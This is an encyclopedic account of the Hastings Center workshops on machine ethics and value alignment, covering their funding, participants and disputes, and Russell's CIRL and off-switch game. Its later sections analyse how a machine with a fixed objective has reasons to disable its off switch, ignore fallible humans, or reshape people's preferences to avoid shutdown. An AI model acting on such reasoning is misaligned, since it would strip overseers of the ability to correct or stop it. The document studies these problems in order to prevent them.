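# The Hastings Center workshops on machine ethics and AI safety, 2016–2018

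## How the project began and what it set out to do

Between 2016 and 2018 the Hastings Center, a bioethics research institute in Garrison, New York, held three two-day workshops on how to make artificial intelligence and robots safe, controllable and sensitive to human values. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston-based non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, funded the workshops. Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale University's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics, led them. He invited people from many fields, but the two groups most important to the plan were the philosophers and computer scientists who worked on machine ethics, and the AI researchers who had recently begun to talk about value alignment. Both groups wanted computers that respect human values, but they had hardly ever worked together.

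### Machine ethics and value alignment

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines that take moral considerations into account in their choices. Most people think first of Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which rank not harming a human above obedience, and obedience above self-preservation. In an interview for Carnegie Council's *Creative Reflections on the History & Role of AI Ethics* (2021), Wallach used the laws to show why the task is hard. A battlefield robot might see a surgeon holding a knife over a soldier. Unless it understands what surgery is, it cannot tell whether the soldier needs protecting. Engineers mostly avoid such problems by programming fixed responses in advance, and Wallach calls the resulting machines "operationally moral". A self-driving car will meet situations its designers never foresaw, so it would need its own routines for judging what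 to do, a stage Wallach calls "functional morality".

Machine ethics began with modest problems. Wallach's final report on the project, *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of AI and Robotics* (draft, December 2018), mentions the example of a robot that brings medicine to a housebound patient who refuses to take it. Philosophers in the field also asked whether a computer could work through the Ten Commandments, utilitarianism or Kant's categorical imperative. By 2015 they had worked on such questions for more than a decade, and Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen had surveyed the results in their book *Moral Machines*. On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* in 2019, Wallach described the community as small, with a mixture of two parts philosophy to one part computer science. The neighbouring field of robot ethics covers the moral questions that arise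 when people design and use robots, whether or not the robots reason morally.

Value alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match human values. Its advocates at the workshops usually meant a particular method, in which the machine learns what people prefer by observing what they do. The programme was new in 2015. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and others had proposed it largely because they were concerned about superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than people. A forerunner was "friendly AI", a phrase the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky coined for the problem of taming such a system.

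In an essay for Wallach's final report, the philosopher Shannon Vallor distinguished value alignment from machine ethics by whether the machine must reason about right and wrong. Vallor wrote that a value-aligned machine's reasoning could be wholly amoral, so long as its goals remained consistent with human values. Machine ethicists want the machine itself to have some capacity for ethical judgement, and many of them doubt that anything less would make it reliably safe.

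AI researchers and moral philosophers had closely related interests but knew little of each other, partly because AI researchers went to their own conferences, read each other's papers and seldom came across philosophers. They also had little practical reason to seek them out. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the panel in Carnegie Council's *Control and Responsible Innovation of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that AI had long been an academic pursuit without much direct effect on the world, so its researchers had not thought much about consequences. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher on the same panel, remembered colleagues assuming that somebody else would deal with the consequences. Different vocabularies also kept the groups apart, as AI researchers wrote about utility and reward functions, while ethicists wrote about duty, justice and virtue.

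Wallach explained on the Future of Life Institute podcast that machine ethicists thought about the simple systems of their day and expected moral abilities to develop in stages. People working on friendly AI and value alignment tended to assume a very capable system from the outset and asked how anyone could keep its values aligned with human values.

The two groups' ignorance of each other's work was somewhat lopsided. Wallach's attendee biography in Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) lists "friendly AI" as one of several names for the field that *Moral Machines* maps, so Wallach already knew of the older programme and counted it as part of machine ethics. By Wallach's account, most of the researchers who talked about value alignment did not know that machine ethics existed. The ethicists, as Wallach has conceded, lacked a close knowledge of current AI research.

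### The Puerto Rico meeting

Wallach discovered the gap in January 2015, when FLI brought leading AI researchers to San Juan, Puerto Rico, for a closed meeting on the future of the field. In 2009 Selman had co-chaired a panel of the main American AI society that reported general scepticism about an "intelligence explosion" and about people losing control of intelligent systems. At San Juan he said that a majority of AI researchers now felt some concern about superintelligence, which he attributed to recent breakthroughs in machine perception and learning. Selman was well placed to judge, but this was one researcher's impression of his colleagues. The guest list gives it some support, since the founders of DeepMind and senior people from Google attended.

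The programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) had sessions on the economy, on how and when people might build human-level AI, and on whether an intelligence explosion was science or fiction. The last morning covered law and ethics. Speakers at the conference included Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist who studies moral judgement, and Heather Roff, who works on the ethics of autonomous weapons. Machine ethics, however, was barely represented. Wallach later said that only two people present had been active in the field, himself and James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, and the programme lists neither as a speaker or panellist. The attendees' biographies make his claim plausible. They include five people from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and three from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, two small organisations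 concerned with the dangers of very advanced AI.

Wallach found other specialists missing as well. Engineering ethicists apply ethical principles to engineering and teach engineers to notice moral problems in their work. Resilience engineers design systems that can recover from a failure with little damage. Specialists in "joint cognitive systems" study how people and automated equipment work together, such as pilots, autopilots and air traffic controllers. Accident analysts study why complicated systems fail, and since Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents* they have used the term "normal accident" for a disaster that happens although no one did anything wrong. All of these specialists had experience with machines that behave in ways their designers did not expect.

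In the final report, Wallach suggested that they were absent because the organisers either knew little about this work or did not think it a high priority. The second explanation is at least plausible, since these fields deal mainly with present and near-future systems, while San Juan focused mainly on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the full range of mental tasks. The criticism applied to Russell and Selman, who had both sat on the scientific organising committee and soon became Wallach's partners.

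Elon Musk, who spoke in the session on the intelligence explosion, soon committed $10 million to FLI for research on AI safety. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER, 2015) welcomed the gift on 15 January and reported that most of it would go to technical AI research and the rest to work involving economics, law, ethics and policy. A year later, in an interview with Shelton (2016), *Shaping tomorrow's smart machines*, Wallach said that the few scholars who argued for responsible innovation in AI had been "in the wilderness" until worry about superintelligence revived. The workshops were thus funded because of fear about machines far in the future, although Wallach's first complaint had been that people who worked on nearer dangers were absent.

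### The grant and its promises

FLI opened its call for proposals on 22 January 2015. Nearly 300 applicants responded, and on 1 July FLI chose 37 projects to share about $7 million (Kumar 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Musk's gift supplied roughly $6 million of this. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, added $1,186,000 after its staff read the applications and concluded that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded.

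The workshop proposal grew out of a conversation between Wallach and Russell, who thought of bringing the scattered specialists together. Selman joined them in the application. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, became the fourth co-chair because the project needed someone who knew how governments and other bodies oversee new technologies. The co-chairs were two AI researchers, an ethicist and a lawyer, so specialists in resilience engineering and accident analysis could take part only as guests.

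The Hastings Center, where Wallach was a senior adviser, submitted the application, with Wallach as principal investigator. The Future of Life Institute recommended $180,000, according to its grant record, *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of Autonomous Machines*. This was close to the average of about $190,000 for the 37 projects in the round. Russell won separate funding in the same competition for a project on how machines might learn what people value.

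The application was based on the view that scholars in many disciplines were working on parts of the same problem, how to design autonomous systems that are beneficial, safe and controllable, often without knowing of each other. As a result, they missed chances to collaborate, overlooked gaps in their own research and repeated work that potential colleagues had already done. Wallach called the remedy "silo-busting".

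The charge that specialists were missing gaps in their own work looks stronger than the charge that they were duplicating each other's. The grant record gives no example of repeated work. The best candidate is the idea that a machine might learn its values, which AI researchers reached by a different route some years after Wallach and Allen discussed it in *Moral Machines*. Wallach and Allen called this the "bottom-up" approach, in contrast to programming explicit rules, and suggested that a system trained to acquire virtues might hold to its values most firmly under pressure. But Wallach acknowledges that the machine learning of 2008 was not capable enough, so the book offered researchers warnings and questions but no working method to copy. On the podcast in 2019, he agreed that machine ethics and value alignment were "very different projects" but said that they were now converging, because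 value alignment researchers had begun to see that their first challenges were much like those the machine ethicists had outlined.

In return for the money the Hastings Center promised a good deal:

- three "solution-directed" workshops with American and international experts, who would also develop joint research projects;
- an outline of a comprehensive plan for ensuring that autonomous systems are demonstrably beneficial and that research on them proceeds responsibly;
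- a research and policy agenda, to appear as a special report of the Center's journal, the *Hastings Center Report*;
- a short version of that agenda in a science or engineering journal;
- two public symposia, one of them webcast and available afterwards on demand.

The grant record is slightly inconsistent about the planned publications. The lay summary mentions "a dedicated edition of a scholarly journal" as well as a special report, while the technical abstract lists only the special report and the short paper. By 2018 the project's largest aim had also narrowed slightly, and the final report describes it as outlining "first steps" in a comprehensive plan. The final report dates the workshops from autumn 2015, probably because the grant period began on 1 September that year, but the first workshop did not meet until April 2016.

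The Hastings Center's project page, *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of Autonomous Machines*, describes other initiatives as piecemeal and the Center's own as the first to address the challenge comprehensively, combining safety procedures, engineering, and legal and ethical oversight. That claim needs qualification, because the San Juan meeting had already brought AI researchers together with economists, lawyers and a few ethicists, and the same grant round paid for a new Oxford-Cambridge centre on AI policy. The Hastings proposal added a wider set of disciplines and a plan to bring them together more than once.

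### The Hastings Center and its way of working

The Hastings Center, which hosted the project, is an independent, non-partisan bioethics institute now called The Hastings Center for Bioethics. The philosopher Daniel Callahan and the psychiatrist Willard Gaylin founded it in 1969 to study the ethical problems that fast-moving medical technologies such as dialysis and ventilators were creating. It started on the second floor of Callahan's house in Hastings-on-Hudson, and Callahan recalled in an anniversary essay for the Center that nobody had yet coined the word "bioethics". The Center has always studied how new machines affect old moral assumptions, and by 2015 it had decades of practice in getting scientists and philosophers to talk to each other.

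Parens and Kaebnick (2026), two of the Center's long-serving scholars, describe its usual approach. The Center picks a specific ethical question raised by an advance in science, medicine or technology. It then forms a fairly small working group with varied expertise and outlooks, which meets several times over a few years, long enough for its members to learn each other's vocabulary. Some groups aim only at understanding. In one project on abortion, which Callahan ran with his wife Sidney, women on both sides of the question met for an extended dialogue. The organisers did not ask anyone to change sides, and nobody did. Other groups aim at practical advice, and one produced guidelines in 1987 on ending life-sustaining treatment. Parens and Kaebnick admit that there is no single Hastings method, and theirs is an insiders' account. It is still directly relevant to the AI project, because Gregory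 Kaebnick was the Center's own investigator on it and helped to design the first workshop.

Wallach's project kept the customary small group, repeated meetings and mix of people who disagreed, but it took on a larger question than usual. Whether and how to stop a patient's treatment is a bounded problem that a group can finish. A comprehensive plan for beneficial autonomous systems covers medicine, transport, weapons and machines that nobody has built yet, and the grant paid for three short meetings.

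Wallach also departed from Callahan's rule of thumb in choosing guests. In *An Interview with Dr. Daniel Callahan, Bioethics Pioneer* (2016), Callahan said that his first rule for controversial subjects was never to invite the leader of a camp, since leaders are usually single-minded. He looked instead for someone in the second or third rank who was still open to argument. Wallach sought out the leaders. He told Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Wendell Wallach*, that his group was small but its members were at the head of their fields, and that he hoped whatever they learned from each other would spread to everyone else.

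## The three workshops and who took part

The first workshop met at the Hastings Center from 24 to 26 April 2016, according to Kumar's profile of Wallach, and twenty-five people came. The four co-chairs planned it with Gregory Kaebnick and the Center's president, Mildred Solomon. They mainly wanted to show participants what people in other fields were doing. Wallach told Kumar he hoped participants would see that they "weren't all reinventing the wheel".

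Much of the time went on introductions. Researchers presented their own problems and heard comments from people trained in other fields, so everyone needed some background in each field. Wallach acknowledges that only the main ideas of each field came across, and that the group could not go far into the technical side of AI, partly because the non-technical guests would have had trouble following. The Hastings Center had promised three "solution-directed" workshops, but the organisers did not intend the first one to produce strategies or proposals. An introductory session was probably necessary because the participants came from many fields and knew little of each other's work, but it left only two more meetings for the promised plan.

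Some guests wanted to know how to program moral sensitivity into a computer, and others cared more about how AI changes society. A few studied how engineers' cognitive biases and conflicts of interest might distort their designs. Representatives came from the World Economic Forum; the US Office of Naval Research, which funds science for the navy; the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that sets technical standards; and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main society for AI researchers. Marchant and Wallach presented an early version of their proposal for governing AI internationally.

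The second workshop, from 30 October to 1 November 2016, went deeper into value alignment and machine ethics. Most of those invited were scientists, with some social theorists, philosophers, ethicists and legal scholars. Several had never worked on making AI beneficial. According to Kumar's profile, the organisers hoped that leading scientists new to the problem would take it up as a serious research programme. This was a sensible way to recruit people, but it meant that scientists were in the majority at the workshop that examined machine ethics most closely. The imbalance may have been smaller than it sounds, since some machine ethicists are computer scientists.

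The third workshop took place in spring 2018, about eighteen months after the second. Wallach (2016) had planned it for April, according to *Silo-Busting*, his slides for a talk at the Future of Life Institute's conference in Asilomar, California. (The title slide is dated 5 January 2016, but this must be a slip for 2017, the year of the conference, because the slides also cover the two workshops of 2016.) By 2018, algorithmic bias, meaning unfair treatment of some groups by automated systems, and the difficulty of explaining how such systems reach their decisions had become central concerns, though both had received little or no attention at San Juan or at the first workshop. People had also begun to worry about the use of AI to manipulate voters through social media.

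The third workshop was planned in the slides as a discussion of "specific practical near-term challenges", and the organisers kept to this. At the Carnegie Council panel in December 2018, Francesca Rossi recalled spending almost a full day, or about half of a two-day meeting, on the next generation of digital assistants such as Siri. The group also worked out guidelines on children and AI, and returned to governance, which the first workshop had covered but the second had not.

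### The participants

Wallach's final report ends with a list of 50 participants. The table sorts them by main work or affiliation, though some would fit in more than one row.

| Field or affiliation | Number | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| AI and robotics research | 18 | Vincent Conitzer, Thomas Dietterich, Anca Dragan, Pascale Fung, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Joe Halpern, Subbarao Kambhampati, Yann LeCun, Michael Littman, Alan Mackworth, Illah Nourbakhsh, Francesca Rossi, Stuart Russell, Bernhard Schölkopf, Bart Selman, Toby Walsh, Daniel Weld, Michael Wellman |
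| Machine ethics and robot ethics | 6 | Colin Allen, Ronald Arkin, Selmer Bringsjord, John Sullins, Shannon Vallor, Wendell Wallach |
| Government, international and standards bodies | 6 | Kay Firth-Butterfield, Amandeep Singh Gill, John Havens, Behzad Kamgar-Parsi, Anja Kaspersen, Erica Kochi |
| Technology companies and non-profits | 5 | Amir Banifatemi, Brandon Belford, Tom Gruber, Josh Storrs Hall, Sean Legassick |
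| Safety of very advanced AI | 4 | Andrew Critch, Daniel Dewey, Laurent Orseau, Nate Soares |
| The Hastings Center | 3 | Gregory Kaebnick, David Roscoe, Mildred Solomon |
| Psychology | 2 | Daniel Kahneman, Gary Marcus |
| Law | 2 | Gillian Hadfield, Gary Marchant |
| People working with automated systems | 2 | Missy Cummings, David Woods |
| Other philosophy and applied ethics | 2 | David Chalmers, Deborah Johnson |

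The list pools all three workshops and does not show who came to which. Each workshop had 20 to 25 participants, or 60 to 75 places in all. If the list is complete, at least half of the people on it came only once. Rossi and Anja Kaspersen, a diplomat, attended all three. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist and a well-known sceptic about existential risk from AI, was at the first, where John Havens of the IEEE recalls meeting him. Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which takes that risk as its starting point, may have come to a different workshop.

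The affiliations on the list also date from 2018. Kaspersen is listed as a United Nations official, but she was at the World Economic Forum at the time of the first workshop and at the International Committee of the Red Cross at the time of the second. Kay Firth-Butterfield, a barrister, is listed under the World Economic Forum, but in April 2016 she was running a technology company's ethics advisory panel. The list is therefore a better record of how far some participants' careers had advanced by 2018 than of which institutions were represented at the first workshop.

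AI researchers were easily the largest group, and many were senior. They included three former presidents of AAAI and its president-elect, Selman, which supports Wallach's claim to have gathered leaders. He also invited a few promising younger people, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell was still a doctoral student at Berkeley when the final report came out. Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Dragan and Critch, all at Berkeley, were among the participants whose work was closest to value alignment.

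The machine and robot ethicists were fewer but came from different traditions. Allen, Sullins and Vallor are philosophers. Arkin is a roboticist who has tried to build ethical restraints into military robots, and Bringsjord is a logician who wants machines to reason from formal moral rules.

Soares, Critch, Dewey and Orseau were the only participants whose jobs mainly concerned the dangers of very advanced AI. Dewey handled grants on the subject at Open Philanthropy, and Orseau was a researcher at Google DeepMind. But Wallach writes that a significant portion of those attending were mainly concerned with preventing harm from AGI or superintelligence, so this group must also have included some of the AI researchers.

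### Who was missing

The list of Hastings participants does not include Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson or James Moor. The Future of Life Institute's *EVA Participant BIOS* (2017), a set of biographies for another meeting, credits the Andersons with establishing machine ethics. They co-chaired a symposium on it in 2005 and published the collection *Machine Ethics* in 2011. Moor was the only other machine ethicist Wallach had counted at San Juan. Allen, Bringsjord and Wallach himself could still represent the field's main ideas.

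It is more surprising that so few people from safety engineering took part, since Wallach had conceived the project partly because such people were absent from San Juan. David Woods is an authority on resilience and on how people and machines work together, and Missy Cummings studies how people operate autonomous systems. Both were strong choices, but they were only two of fifty participants. Wallach also counts disaster analysts and testing specialists among those represented, but he may have meant Woods and Cummings, since no one else's title indicates such expertise.

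Social scientists were scarce too. Kahneman and Marcus are psychologists, but nobody on the list held a post in economics or sociology. About forty of the fifty worked in the United States, and none came from an institution in Africa, Latin America or mainland China. The list also included no one from a trade union, a consumer group or AI Now, a research institute that Wallach credits with important work on bias.

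Rossi had enjoyed the mixture of disciplines at Hastings, but at the Carnegie Council panel she said that newer initiatives needed more than experts in AI and social science, and that they should also hear from the people the technology would affect.

The list of participants in the appendix may be incomplete. Carla Gomes, a computer scientist, wrote an essay on trustworthy AI with Selman for the final report, and Wallach introduces it as the work of workshop participants. Her name is not on the list, so he either used the phrase loosely or left her out by mistake.

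### Topics set aside

The workshops excluded three large subjects: lethal autonomous weapons, unemployment caused by technology, and explicitly legal questions. Wallach's Asilomar slides list them as excluded from the first workshop. In the final report, he writes that the participants agreed to this because other groups were giving these topics more serious attention, and because the topics would have distracted them from subjects on which they could make some progress. At the Carnegie Council panel, he gave a similar reason for leaving algorithmic bias out of the report, although the group had discussed it early on.

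The rule was loose. In the introduction to the final report, Wallach lists unemployment and autonomous weapons among the issues the workshops addressed, but three pages later he lists them among those the workshops put aside. He explains that they came up occasionally. Havens recalled learning a great deal about the "legal landscape" at the first workshop, although law was excluded from it according to the slides. The organisers had a law professor as co-chair and a session on governance, so they can hardly have meant to exclude every question of oversight. They probably meant narrower matters, such as who is liable when a machine causes harm.

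Unemployment was the easiest of the three topics to leave out because Wallach regards AI's effect on jobs as a matter for social theorists and policymakers. He wanted the workshops to address problems whose technical and social questions are hard to separate.

Autonomous weapons fit that description less well, because whether a machine can tell a soldier from a civilian is a technical question as well as a moral and legal one. Governments were already discussing the weapons at the United Nations in Geneva, which supports Wallach's reason for leaving them out. But the project had people who were unusually well qualified to discuss them. Arkin had argued that robots might one day behave more humanely in battle than soldiers do, Walsh was campaigning for a ban, and Gill was India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament. The AI researchers might have learned a good deal from them. Russell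 told the Carnegie Council audience that the AI community had been "completely asleep at the wheel" on autonomous weapons, and he wanted AAAI to adopt a rule against building machines that can decide to kill people. However, a debate between Arkin and Walsh could easily have taken up two days.

### How participants described the discussions

At Asilomar, after two of the three workshops, Wallach listed the tensions he had seen so far. They included misunderstandings of each other's terms, with a separate entry for the language of ethics, and disagreements about whether to concentrate on present systems or on AGI and about how hard the whole task was. He also noted a divide between social theorists and scientists or engineers, and another between "naysaying" and looking for "ways forward".

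The final report lists only three tensions, all about substance. Two concern AGI, and the third is the dispute between value alignment and machine ethics. The troubles with vocabulary and temperament may have eased by 2018, or Wallach may have thought them out of place in a formal report.

Participants disagreed about whether value alignment could be solved, particularly at the second workshop. Wallach told Kumar that philosophers and social scientists tend to overplay the difficulties and computer scientists to underplay them. The remark is more credible because Wallach, a machine ethicist, was criticising his own side as well as the other. He added that people with their own goals and projects find it hard to hear that they may be "a little naïve".

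Wallach suggested how the two sides could help each other. If a machine's utility function, the formula by which it ranks outcomes, needed 100,000 inputs, he said, AI researchers might think of 50,000 or 60,000 by themselves. They would then discover that people who had thought longer about applied ethics were sensitive to things the researchers had never considered. The numbers are only an illustration, but the example rather favours the AI researchers because it assumes that human values belong in a utility function, which many of the ethicists disputed.

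Wallach writes in the final report that the AI researchers were open to the ethicists but doubted that they had much to offer, and tended to think the ethicists overcomplicated things. The ethicists found the researchers' proposals too simple. Russell gave the Carnegie Council audience a similar but more good-humoured account, saying that ethicists and philosophers often told the AI people to read this or that because there was more to the question than they imagined.

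In his essay for the final report, David Roscoe calls himself the only layperson in the room and describes a different division, a tension between insiders and outsiders. The insiders were the executives, engineers and computer scientists who make AI, and the outsiders were people worried about its effects, including bioethicists, lawyers and psychologists. He writes that the two groups challenged one another respectfully and hoped that real collaboration would give outsiders some influence over the course of AI. But there was also a "nagging concern" that it might not, leaving outsiders little choice but to trust the insiders to decide for everyone.

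Roscoe was an outsider to AI but not to the Hastings Center, whose *Annual Report 2018* identifies him as chair of its advisory council and a former chair of its board. Wallach and Russell were co-chairs, and Rossi contributed to the final report, so all these descriptions come from people with a stake in the workshops' success. That is some reason to discount their praise for the courteous tone, but less reason to doubt the friction they described, which they had no obvious motive to exaggerate.

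## The value alignment position: machines that learn what people want

Stuart Russell made the case for value alignment in "Towards Provably Beneficial AI", his essay for Wallach's final report. He traces the problem to the way AI's founders defined intelligence. They reasonably considered people intelligent to the extent that their actions are likely to achieve their objectives, then applied the same definition to machines. But machines have no objectives of their own, so designers had to supply them. Economists, statisticians and control engineers work in much the same way, writing down a quantity such as utility, error or cost and looking for whatever maximizes or minimizes it.

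Russell accepts that this method is powerful, but he objects that nobody can reliably write down the right objective. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and he got exactly what he asked for. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it is running had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". In an example from Russell's textbook, a cleaning robot rewarded for picking up dirt does best by repeatedly dumping the dirt out and picking it up again.

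Wiener thought that mistakes of this kind mattered little while machines were stupid and had only local effects, because people could reset them and try again. Russell expected people to lose that option once machines were more capable than their designers and connected to the internet. He did not think such machines were close, but he believed much simpler ones had already done great damage. By his account, the algorithms that select what people see on social media pushed hundreds of millions of users towards extreme political views, because that made their clicks easier to predict. He cited no study for this, but his argument depends only on the weaker claim that a system can have serious effects its designers never intended.

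He therefore proposed instead that a machine is beneficial to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve our objectives. This is difficult because those objectives are in us, not in the machine. In the simplest version of his model, the world contains one human and one machine. The human acts roughly according to their own preferences. The machine's only objective is to satisfy those preferences, and it is explicitly uncertain what they are. Russell wanted to build in this uncertainty, which engineers would normally treat as a defect.

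### From watching people to learning from them

This proposal builds on an older technique called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which scores outcomes, and the machine searches for the behaviour that earns the highest score. In IRL, the machine observes behaviour and infers which reward function would make that behaviour the best choice.

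Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) explained in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that plain IRL has two flaws as a method of value alignment. The first is that the robot adopts the person's goals as its own, so a robot that learns that someone wants coffee in the morning would want coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent objective of maximising the human's reward. The second flaw is harder to fix. IRL assumes that people act as efficiently as they can, as if nobody were watching, but someone who makes coffee that way teaches the robot poorly. A good teacher would stop to show the robot where the spare supplies are and what to do if someone leaves the pot on the hot plate.

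Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) makes room for teaching by treating the problem as a game between a human and a robot. The formal definition has these parts:

- a set of possible states of the world;
- a set of actions for the human and another for the robot;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and both players' actions;
- a reward function that both players share, with parameters, written θ, that represent what the human cares about;
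- a probability distribution over starting states and values of θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

The game starts with a randomly chosen state and θ, and only the human sees θ. In each round, both players see the current state, choose their actions and then see what the other did. They earn the same reward, but the robot doesn't observe it, because it could otherwise use the reward to work out the human's preferences. It has to learn about θ from what the human does. Because the reward is shared, both players benefit when the human teaches and the robot learns, so nobody has to program teaching or learning as a separate goal.

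In one example from the paper, a woman values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. She can make two items, and then a robot can make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Without the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. But if she did that here, the robot would infer that she strongly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 1, which is 0.02 less, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

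Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran simulations in which a robot had to learn which parts of a map were valuable. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, it learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from expert ones. The demonstrators were algorithms, so the experiment shows how an ideal teacher should behave, not whether people would teach that well. The games are very hard to solve exactly. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presented a method that cut the computation by an exponential factor and did not require the human to be rational.

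### The off-switch game

Russell's essay claims that a machine that plays the CIRL game well will ask permission, act cautiously when guidance is unclear and let people switch it off. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to do the opposite, even if it has no instinct for survival. As Russell likes to put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and the machine will fail at almost any task if someone turns it off first.

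The four researchers who introduced CIRL also tested the claim in a very small model. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a machine that is considering a single action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or defer by announcing the action and waiting while the human either allows it or switches the machine off.

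Suppose the machine thinks that the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The options then have these expected values:

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a perfectly rational human is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad.

Deferring beats the next best option by 4, which is the expected loss that the human prevents. The machine lets her use the switch because her decision gives it information it lacks, so it does not need to value obedience. If she pressed the switch at random, deferring would lose this advantage. With a random press half the time, it would be worth only 1.

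People also make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, she wrongly stops a good action with probability 0.6*e* and wrongly allows a bad one with probability 0.4*e*. Each mistake lowers the payoff by 10, so deferring is worth 6 − 10*e*. At *e* = 0.4 this equals 2, the same as acting at once. If *e* is higher, the machine does better to ignore her.

The machine's confidence matters just as much. In the table, the payoffs stay at +10 and −10, and only the probability that the action is good changes.

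| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Gain from deferring | Human error rate at which the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

With these payoffs, the machine defers only while it thinks its own chance of being wrong is higher than the human's. When it is certain, a human who never errs can tell it nothing new, so it is indifferent between deferring and acting. If she might err, it should act without her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought this was sometimes right. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not give the child an off switch. But by the same reasoning, a machine that is certain but mistaken should also act without the human if she might err.

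A machine is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, so designers cannot solve this problem by making it as doubtful as possible. A machine that exaggerates its uncertainty defers more often but is less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

Two other workshop participants had approached the off switch differently. Nate Soares and his co-authors tried in 2015 to adjust a machine's utility function so that it would accept shutdown, but at best they could make it indifferent between disabling the switch and turning itself off. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied how a machine could keep learning properly even if people sometimes interrupted it. Russell's approach was more ambitious because it gave the machine a positive reason to keep the switch working.

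### Many people, and real ones

Russell's group already had the basic idea of CIRL when the first workshop met in April 2016. In the final report, he credits the workshops with making clear to him how much of the remaining work lay in subjects that social scientists and philosophers had long studied. The simple model contains one human who acts more or less rationally, but a useful machine would have to serve many people who act less rationally.

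If people want different things, the machine has to weigh their preferences against each other, and simply adding them up causes well-known problems. Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a creature that gets so much more satisfaction from everything than anyone else does that giving it everything produces the largest total. Russell points out that people would have a reason to pose as utility monsters to get more of the machine's help. Derek Parfit's "Repugnant Conclusion" is that a large enough population with lives barely worth living can have a higher total than a smaller one whose members live well. Some people also want others to suffer, and Russell asks, without answering, whether machines should ignore preferences that come from sadism, envy or malice.

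He and two colleagues added a puzzle about a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955, which many utilitarians cite in support of adding up utilities. Suppose the members of a group and whoever decides on their behalf all maximise expected utility, and the decider respects every preference the members share. The decider must then be maximising a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with fixed weights. But this holds only if everyone agrees about how likely different events are.

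Nishant Desai, Andrew Critch (who also attended the workshops) and Russell dropped that condition in a 2018 paper on "negotiable reinforcement learning". They looked for policies that are Pareto optimal, meaning no other policy would be better for one person, by that person's own estimate, without being worse for somebody else. Under such a policy, the weights must change over time in favour of people whose predictions come true. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), which contains a version of this result, notes that Harsanyi's fixed weights are the special case in which everyone has the same beliefs.

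Suppose two people share a machine that starts by giving their preferences equal weight. One thinks there is an 80% chance of a wet summer, and the other thinks the chance is 20%. The machine multiplies each person's weight by the probability they gave to what actually happened. After a wet summer, the first person's preferences count four times as much as the second's, and after a dry one the reverse is true. Both can accept this beforehand, since each expects to gain from it. Russell sees this as a more flexible and efficient kind of social contract, but he also finds its consequences for moral philosophy "unsettling". Few people think that someone's welfare matters less because they are bad at forecasting.

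Even one person's wants are hard to infer from their behaviour. When a chess player blunders, a machine should not conclude that the player wanted to lose. To infer the player's aim from the move, it has to account for the limits of human calculation. It also has to account for the biases psychologists have found in human judgement, the influence of emotion, and people's habit of following earlier plans instead of working out the best action each time.

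Daniel Kahneman, another participant, had raised a deeper difficulty. He argues that each of us has an experiencing self and a remembering self, which can disagree about how good an experience was. Russell asks which self the machine should serve. More observation would not settle this, since it could reveal only that the two selves disagree. Many of the machine ethicists went further and doubted that preferences were the right thing to learn at all. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a related doubt about CIRL, which assumes that a person has a utility function and makes the machine uncertain about which one it is.

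People's preferences also change as they grow up, gain experience and influence each other, whereas the formal definition of CIRL keeps θ fixed throughout the game. A machine can therefore satisfy people by changing what they want to fit what they already have. Russell's complaint about social media is an example. An off switch would offer little protection, since people whose preferences the machine had already changed might see no reason to press it. Russell asks for a philosophical account of when a change in preferences is rational, and for technical methods to stop machines from changing preferences this way, but he offers neither.

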